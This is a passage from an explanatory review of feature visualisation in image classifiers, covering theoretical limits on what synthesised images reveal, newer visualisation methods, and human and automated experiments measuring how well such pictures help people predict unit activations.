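A perfect visualisation would be the same for both units, because their lowest and highest points are identical. But at the midpoint, one unit is almost inactive and the other is almost at its maximum. Someone predicting the activation there from it can do no better than guess 0.5, which is wrong by 0.45 for either unit.

For any function, guessing halfway between the minimum and the maximum is never wrong by more than half the range:

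```
largest error ≤ (maximum − minimum) / 2
```

Always guessing the midpoint of a neural network unit's range takes no skill, and the guess is never wrong by more than half the range. The theorem is that no method of prediction can guarantee a smaller error. For every unit and every method, there is another possible unit with the same lowest and highest points for which the method is wrong somewhere by at least half the range. The proof uses two units that share those points but differ at another input, where one takes the minimum value and the other the maximum, so any prediction for that input is wrong by at least half the range for one of them.

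Knowing more about the function helps surprisingly little. The table lists the main cases and three things one might want to predict for a new input.

| What one knows about the function | The exact value? | The approximate value? | Whether it is nearer the maximum or the minimum? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No | No |
| It is a neural network, even a trained one | No | No | No |
| It can't change faster than a known rate | No | No | Only if the rate is low |
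| It always rises or always falls | No | No | No |
| It is convex (bowl-shaped) | No | No | No |
| It is a weighted sum of several inputs plus a constant | No | No | No |
| It is a straight line with one input | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The weighted sum is perhaps the most surprising "no", because a single filter before its ReLU is a weighted sum. If pixels range from 0 to 9, the best patch has a 9 wherever the weight is positive and a 0 wherever it is negative. The patch shows the sign of each weight but not its size, so weights of 1 and 0.01 look the same. If the limit is instead on the sum of the squared pixel values, the best patch also shows the relative sizes of the weights. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that regularisation could make such functions predictable, so constraining the image can sometimes make it more informative.

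One objection is that the theorem proves only that a misleading unit is possible, not that training often produces one. Geirhos and colleagues reply that their counterexamples are simple functions that a network could easily learn, but they leave open how often this happens. Even if training rarely produces such units, someone with access to a network can manipulate its visualisations while hardly changing its behaviour on photographs.

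The theorem also assumes that the viewer has only the two extreme points and their values. A researcher usually has the weights and many photographs too, and can measure the activation for any image, including the midpoint, instead of guessing it. The result therefore rules out relying on synthesised images alone, which *Feature Visualization* never recommended. It also does not favour top-activating photographs, because Geirhos and colleagues say that the same argument extends to them. Two units can share their five strongest photographs and respond differently to nearly all other images.

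If simpler functions are easier to predict, simpler units should be easier for people to understand. Geirhos and colleagues tested this with 84 Inception-V1 units that earlier experiments had scored for how well people understood them. They optimised images starting from photographs and measured how sharply the optimisation path turned. Units with straighter paths tended to be easier to understand, with a rank correlation of −0.36 between turning and understanding. They call the evidence preliminary because the correlation held only for the first few steps and another measure of straightness showed no relationship.

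### Images that imitate photographs

Recent methods try to make the images more natural without relying on a regulariser chosen by eye. Görgün and colleagues record the activations of a set of real reference images in several layers, then adjust the synthesised image until each channel has a similar distribution of values, instead of maximising the activation. To compare two distributions, the method sorts both sets of values and matches the highest with the highest, the second highest with the second highest, and so on. If a channel outputs 9, 2, 0 and 0 for a real image and 9, 9, 9 and 0 for the synthesised one, the second and third values are far too high. Matching the distributions therefore discourages repeated patterns such as the stripes in the edge example.

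For hidden units, the method also weights each activation by its relevance to the unit, which it estimates with an attribution method. Grass that is present but has little relevance to the unit therefore gets little weight.

Görgün and colleagues compared their new images with ones made by the older method from *Feature Visualization*, for classes in five networks. An image optimised for a class should at least get that class's label from the same network. With ResNet-50, only 21.3% of the older images did, compared with 99.9% of the new ones. The older method's success rate ranged from 15.5% to 60.1% across the five networks. An image can fail this test because optimising it for one label can raise another label's score even more. CLIP, a separate model, recognised the class in 66.6% of the new ResNet-50 images, 6.7% of the older ones and 69.1% of real photographs. The older method's settings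 came from work on GoogLeNet, so they may have suited the newer networks badly.

This improvement makes the method depend on photographs again. For a class, the reference images are random photographs of that class. An image that matches their activations will probably resemble the class even if the network relies on something else to classify it, so a recognisable image is weak evidence of how the network decides. For a hidden unit, the references are the patches that activate it most. If these all show dogs and the unit also responds to flowers, the synthesised image will show a dog.

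Zhou and colleagues, whose 2026 paper criticised activation thresholds, propose a compromise between photographs and extreme images. Their method aims to draw images with the probability

```
q(x) ∝ p(x) × exp(β × s(x))
```

where *p* is how common an image is in the natural world, *s* is the activation and β sets how much the activation counts. With β at 0, this gives random natural images. With β at 1, an image with an activation of 2 becomes about 7.4 times as likely as an equally common image with an activation of 0. They prove that, among all distributions with the same average activation, this one stays closest to natural images. In their simulation, it was closer than a distribution that keeps only values above a threshold.

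Zhou and colleagues get *p* from a diffusion model, an image generator that turns noise into a picture step by step, and steer the model with the activations of features in DINOv3. The samples can therefore show several facets and moderate activations. But the generator learned what a natural image looks like from its own training data, so it is again unclear how much of the picture comes from the generator. Görgün and colleagues raise this objection to generators in general.

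Other researchers apply the older method to new targets. *SALVE* (2025) uses it for features from sparse autoencoders, with random transformations and penalties on large pixel values and total variation. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) adapts it to features inside image generators. The method still needs a regulariser with new targets. *Probing the Probes* (2025) synthesised images for directions that stand for concepts such as "boat" and "horse", and notes that unconstrained optimisation often produces the same fine patterns.

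### What they add to photographs

After adding its regulariser, *Probing the Probes* found the synthesised images consistent with photographs of the same concepts. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports similar agreement between synthesised images and the pieces of photographs that best matched a concept. This is encouraging, but if photographs have to confirm what a synthesised image shows, one might as well look only at the photographs. Photographs pass Geirhos and colleagues' test by definition, and in experiments people have found them more helpful than synthesised images. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, an opinion piece, puts feature visualisation first in a list of interpretability findings that did not hold up over time.

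That verdict seems too sweeping. *Feature Visualization* shows units whose responses are unclear from the photographs that activate them most, while the synthesised images suggest a specific part or texture. Researchers can also use optimisation to answer questions for which no suitable photographs exist, such as what would activate two units at once. Adding a unit for black and white to one for mosaics produced a black-and-white mosaic.

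The advantage is clearest for features missing from the dataset. Suppose somebody has trained a network to label any picture with a small yellow sticker as a bus. If no photograph in the dataset contains the sticker, ranking the photographs will not reveal its effect. An optimised image for "bus" might contain yellow squares, though the regulariser could smooth them away.

Geirhos and colleagues recommend using synthesised images to explore rather than confirm, and always together with other methods. To confirm a hypothesis about unit 143, a researcher would write down predictions and then measure the unit's activation on photographs of short-haired dogs, poodles, fur coats and brown wooden spoons.

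## What people can predict from the pictures

If a picture explains a unit, someone who has seen it should predict the unit's response to new images better than someone who hasn't. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, writes this test as a difference between two probabilities:

```
utility = P(correct prediction | with explanation) − P(correct prediction | no explanation)
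```

People can often guess quite well without a picture, so a study needs to subtract their accuracy without it from their accuracy with it. If they are right 60% of the time without the picture and 67% with it, the picture adds 7 percentage points, however clear it looks.

Most experiments of this kind offer two answers, so random guessing gives 50% correct on average. If people guess at random whenever they don't know the answer, a score of 67% means they knew it in about 34 trials out of 100, and 60% means they knew it in about 20.

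### Choosing between two photographs

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested how well people could predict channel activations in the middle of InceptionV1 from pictures. On each trial, participants saw two photographs, one that activated a channel very strongly and one that activated it very weakly, and had to pick the strong one. Some trials had no reference images. The others also showed nine images that activated the channel strongly and nine that activated it weakly, which were either ImageNet photographs or images synthesised with the method from *Feature Visualization*. After every answer, participants learned whether they were right.

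Ten people who knew about ConvNets took part in the main experiment, which covered 45 channels. They were right 92% of the time with photographs, 82% with synthesised images and close to half the time with no references. With photographs, which the researchers had included only as a baseline, they were also more confident and gave correct answers about 3.7 seconds faster.

In a second experiment, 23 people, ten of them experts, answered correctly 91% of the time with photographs and 72% of the time with synthesised images. Experts did not do significantly better than the others. When participants saw only one strongly activating reference image, they were still correct 73% of the time with a photograph and about 65% of the time with a synthesised image.

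The photographs had an obvious advantage because the questions were photographs too. Someone who has seen nine spotted dogs can choose a spotted dog over a bus without knowing what the channel detects. Borowski and colleagues reply that these methods are meant to explain how units behave on natural images. That justifies the choice of questions, but it doesn't show whether participants had understood the channel or only matched similar pictures. The researchers admit they were often surprised that participants had found the right answer.

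The synthesised images also produced activations about ten times as high as the photographs did. When the researchers stopped the optimisation early to match the photographs' activations, the images hardly resembled anything meaningful.

### Hand-picked and random channels

To test whether hand-picked channels are easier to understand than typical ones, Borowski and colleagues chose nine of their 45 channels for being interpretable, mostly from an overview in *Feature Visualization*, and the other 36 at random. Participants did slightly better on the hand-picked channels. The difference was not significant for photographs (*p* = 0.59) or synthesised images (*p* = 0.18) alone, but it was significant when the researchers combined the two (*p* = 0.035). They conclude that hand-picking has at most a small effect.

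This result offers only slight reassurance about cherry-picked channels. With ten people and nine hand-picked channels, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference, and an average of 92% with photographs left little room for improvement. The hand-picked channels also all came from one type of branch in the network, while the random ones came from four.

The task may also hide differences between channels. A polysemantic channel can still be easy to predict if its most extreme photographs all show the same kind of thing, so the result doesn't show that random channels have meanings as clear as those of the hand-picked ones. It also concerns only the choice of channels, not the choice of photographs or optimisation runs.

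### Covering part of a photograph

Dogs' heads and dogs' fur usually appear together, so people can often pick the right photograph without knowing which of the two the unit responds to. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* describes an experiment that makes this harder. Participants saw a photograph that strongly activated a unit, along with two copies in which a square patch covered about 16% of the picture. One copy had the patch where it lowered the activation most, and the other had it where it left the activation highest. Participants had to choose the copy with the higher activation.

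The task is based on the idea that someone who knows what causes an effect can predict what happens when an intervention removes the cause. Both copies show the same dog, so knowing that the unit responds to photographs of dogs doesn't help. To answer reliably, a participant has to know whether the head or the fur matters.

The study tested five conditions, each with 50 online participants and the same 18 units. With no reference images, people were right 60% of the time. With synthesised images, they were right 67% of the time (68% according to the abstract). They scored between 66% and 67% with top-activating photographs, with a mixture of photographs and synthesised images, and with photographs blurred except for the most important patch. The result for the blurred photographs is the most surprising, because those photographs showed people where to look. Perhaps part of the difficulty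 was finding the same feature in a new photograph.

People can do better than chance without reference images because some parts of a photograph look more important than others. Always choosing the copy that hid less of the main object was right 63% of the time, as was always choosing the copy whose patch covered the more uniform area. People who saw the reference images did only about four percentage points better than these simple rules.

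Carelessness probably doesn't explain the low scores, because the two lead authors took the test and scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the online participants. But the patches were large and all the same size, so one patch could cover several features, and the two patches could overlap. People also did better when the two copies differed more in activation. A test with smaller or better-fitting patches might show a larger benefit.

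The same study repeated Borowski and colleagues' comparison online, with 130 people per condition:

| Task | No references | Synthesised images | Top-activating photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two photographs, in the laboratory | Close to 50% | 82% | 92% |
| Two photographs, online | Not tested | 65% | 84% |
| Two partly covered copies, online | 60% | 67% | 66–67% |

Photographs kept their lead over synthesised images online but lost it when both answers were copies of the same picture. This suggests that much of the lead came from the reference photographs resembling the correct answer. Synthesised images did no better than photographs on the task where they should have helped most, given their supposed strength in separating causes from things that only accompany them.

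### Newer networks and less extreme photographs

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) used the two-photograph task to compare nine image classifiers. The classifiers ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million weights, to a model with 89 million, and some had trained on 400 million images instead of about one million. More than 1,900 people answered questions about 767 units, most of them picked at random.

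With photographs as references, people scored around 80% for every network. None of the newer networks was easier to understand than GoogLeNet, and the most recent designs did slightly worse. Synthesised images helped less than photographs for all nine networks. A network trained to resist adversarial examples produced more useful synthesised images than its ordinary counterpart, but photographs were still better.

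These scores come from the easiest possible questions, in which the two answers were the ImageNet photographs that activate a unit most and least. Zimmermann and colleagues then made the questions harder for two of the networks by using photographs at the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile of a unit's activations. A photograph at the 99th percentile still activates the unit strongly, since only about 13,000 of ImageNet's 1.3 million training photographs activate it more. Even so, accuracy dropped sharply, and with synthesised images it fell almost to chance. The units that were easiest to predict with the most extreme photographs weren't necessarily easy to predict on the harder questions.

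The harder questions could be unfair if a unit's activations formed separate groups, because the references might then show one kind of image and the questions another. The researchers found a single smooth peak instead, and concluded that the harder questions tested the same kind of behaviour. But a single peak can contain more than one kind of image. The earlier hypothetical unit, with average activations of 10 for dogs and 8 for flowers, also has a single peak. In that dataset, flowers make up about 7% of the photographs at the 99th percentile and 24% at the 85th, although the nine photographs with the highest activations will usually all be dogs.

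Some participants may therefore have failed because the references left out things the unit responds to. The harder test would still be fair, because calling the unit a dog detector is a claim about these photographs too.

Zimmermann and colleagues also checked whether a unit is easier to understand if its feature map has one concentrated area of activity, and found no reliable relationship. A bright spot on a cat's ear therefore does not mean that people will be able to predict what else activates the channel.

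### Replacing people with a similarity score

Testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units in this way would cost about $25,000. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, therefore had software answer the questions. It uses DreamSim, a model trained to judge the similarity of two images roughly as people do, and works as follows:

1. Measure how similar each of the two photographs in the question is to the strongly activating references, on average.
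2. Subtract its average similarity to the weakly activating references.
3. Subtract the result for the weakly activating photograph from the result for the strongly activating one.
4. Convert this difference into a probability of answering correctly, and average it over 20 questions.

Suppose the correct photograph has a similarity of 0.6 to the strong references and 0.3 to the weak ones, and the wrong photograph has 0.4 and 0.5. Subtracting the weak similarity from the strong one gives 0.3 for the correct photograph and −0.1 for the wrong one. The difference is 0.4, so the software favours the correct answer.

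The score agreed closely with the human results, with a correlation of 0.98 for network averages and 0.80 for single units. Only about 30 people had judged each unit, so the human scores contain some noise, and even a perfect method would be expected to reach only about 0.82 for single units. The researchers also used the score to choose the units it predicted would be easiest and hardest among those nobody had tested. Results from 236 new participants matched the predictions.

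Measures that don't involve people can miss what helps people. *A psychophysics approach for quantitative comparison of interpretable computer vision models* (2019) compared three methods of explaining a network's decisions by hiding parts of the image. People's accuracy gave a clear ranking of the methods, but the network's own accuracy didn't. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) introduced automatic measures of how clear a unit's examples are and whether they have several distinct meanings, and compared these measures with human judgement in user studies.

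The software in the 2024 study is told only which images activate a unit strongly or weakly, and it answers by comparing how the images look. If this predicts people's scores almost as well as the noise allows, the original task may mostly measure how much a unit's extreme photographs resemble each other. People might still be using a deeper understanding, but they wouldn't need it to do the task.

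Zimmermann and colleagues used the automatic score to compare more than 70 million units in 835 models. The models' averages ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, with GoogLeNet the highest. More accurate classifiers tended to have lower scores, with a correlation of −0.54. In a ResNet-50 tracked through training, the score was above chance before training began, apparently because many units responded to colour, so people can probably predict some units that have learned nothing. The score rose to about 0.93 after the first pass through the data, then declined while the network's accuracy kept improving.

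### Right answers by elimination

Participants in the two-photograph task may also choose correctly without knowing what activates a unit. If all the weakly activating reference images show corn and one of the two photographs shows corn, participants can pick the other by elimination.

In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) kept the weakly activating reference images but replaced the strongly activating ones with photographs from the middle of the unit's activation range, which give little information about what it detects. If people relied on the strong references, they should then have been right half the time, but they scored 60.0% for a ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, a vision transformer.

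In the 2023 study, the ResNet-50 looked slightly more interpretable than the other model, with 83% against 80%. Colin and colleagues calculate that the order reverses when measured from these new baselines, with gains of 23 points for the ResNet-50 and 27 for the other model. But elimination can't explain all of the earlier success, because Borowski and colleagues' participants beat chance with one strong reference and no weak ones.

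What a unit doesn't respond to is a fact about the unit, but it may have little to do with what the network uses. Borowski and colleagues measured activations before the ReLU, and the average activations for their weakly activating images were negative. The ReLU sets negative values to zero, so much of what makes these images extreme never reaches the next layer.

In Colin and colleagues' own test, participants see a synthesised image, nine top-activating photographs and heatmaps showing where a feature was active in them. They then click on the place in a new photograph where they expect the feature to be active, so they can't find the answer by eliminating a wrong option. Chance performance scores 50, and the maximum is 100. The features came from sparse autoencoders trained on six vision transformers. The analysis included 377 people across this test and a second one, in which participants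 described features in words.

The median click scores ranged from 71 for DINOv2 to 86 for a transformer trained on labelled images. Yet people were most confident when describing DINOv2's features, even though their descriptions agreed less than for any other model. Pictures can evidently make people feel they understand a feature better than their predictions show.

The experiment was designed to compare networks, so its main results don't include a group that clicked without seeing any references. Such a group would probably score above 50 by clicking on the main object, just as people in the occlusion experiment did better than chance without help. It is therefore unclear how many of the points above 50 came from the pictures.

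Networks whose features had more concentrated heatmaps also got higher click scores, with a correlation of 0.91. The 2023 analysis found that concentrated feature maps don't make units easier to understand, but it compared individual units, while the new correlation compares averages for only six networks. Both results could hold if concentrated maps are typical of networks with understandable features but aren't a reliable sign that any one feature is understandable.

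### Feature maps and decisions

None of these experiments tested the raw grids of feature maps that appear in tutorials. Participants mostly saw whole images as references. Colin and colleagues' heatmaps are the most similar to those grids, but they came from an attribution method, and participants saw them for nine top-activating photographs at once. A tutorial usually shows a single photograph that wasn't chosen for activating the channel.

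A simple, direct test would show two groups the same photograph of a cat, but show only one group a channel's feature map for it. Both groups would then predict which of two new photographs activates the channel more, and where. Half of the feature maps could use per-channel normalisation and half a range fixed over a dataset, to test whether the scale affects people's predictions. The new photographs should cover the channel's whole activation range, because accuracy on photographs with extreme activations is a poor guide to accuracy on ordinary ones.

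The benefit might well be small. Even with a photograph chosen for its high activation, people were right only 73% of the time, and those questions used extreme photographs. But a feature map adds information about location, which most of these experiments didn't test because they averaged each channel over all its positions.

Even perfect predictions about a channel would not explain a decision, since later layers may ignore the channel. *Understanding AI from the Inside* includes a measure that is closer to what people want from an explanation:

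```
debugging utility = P(error fixed | with explanation) − P(error fixed | no explanation)
```

One could test feature maps by giving engineers the network that labels anything with a yellow sticker as a bus, telling them only that it makes mistakes, and comparing how many fix it with and without the maps.
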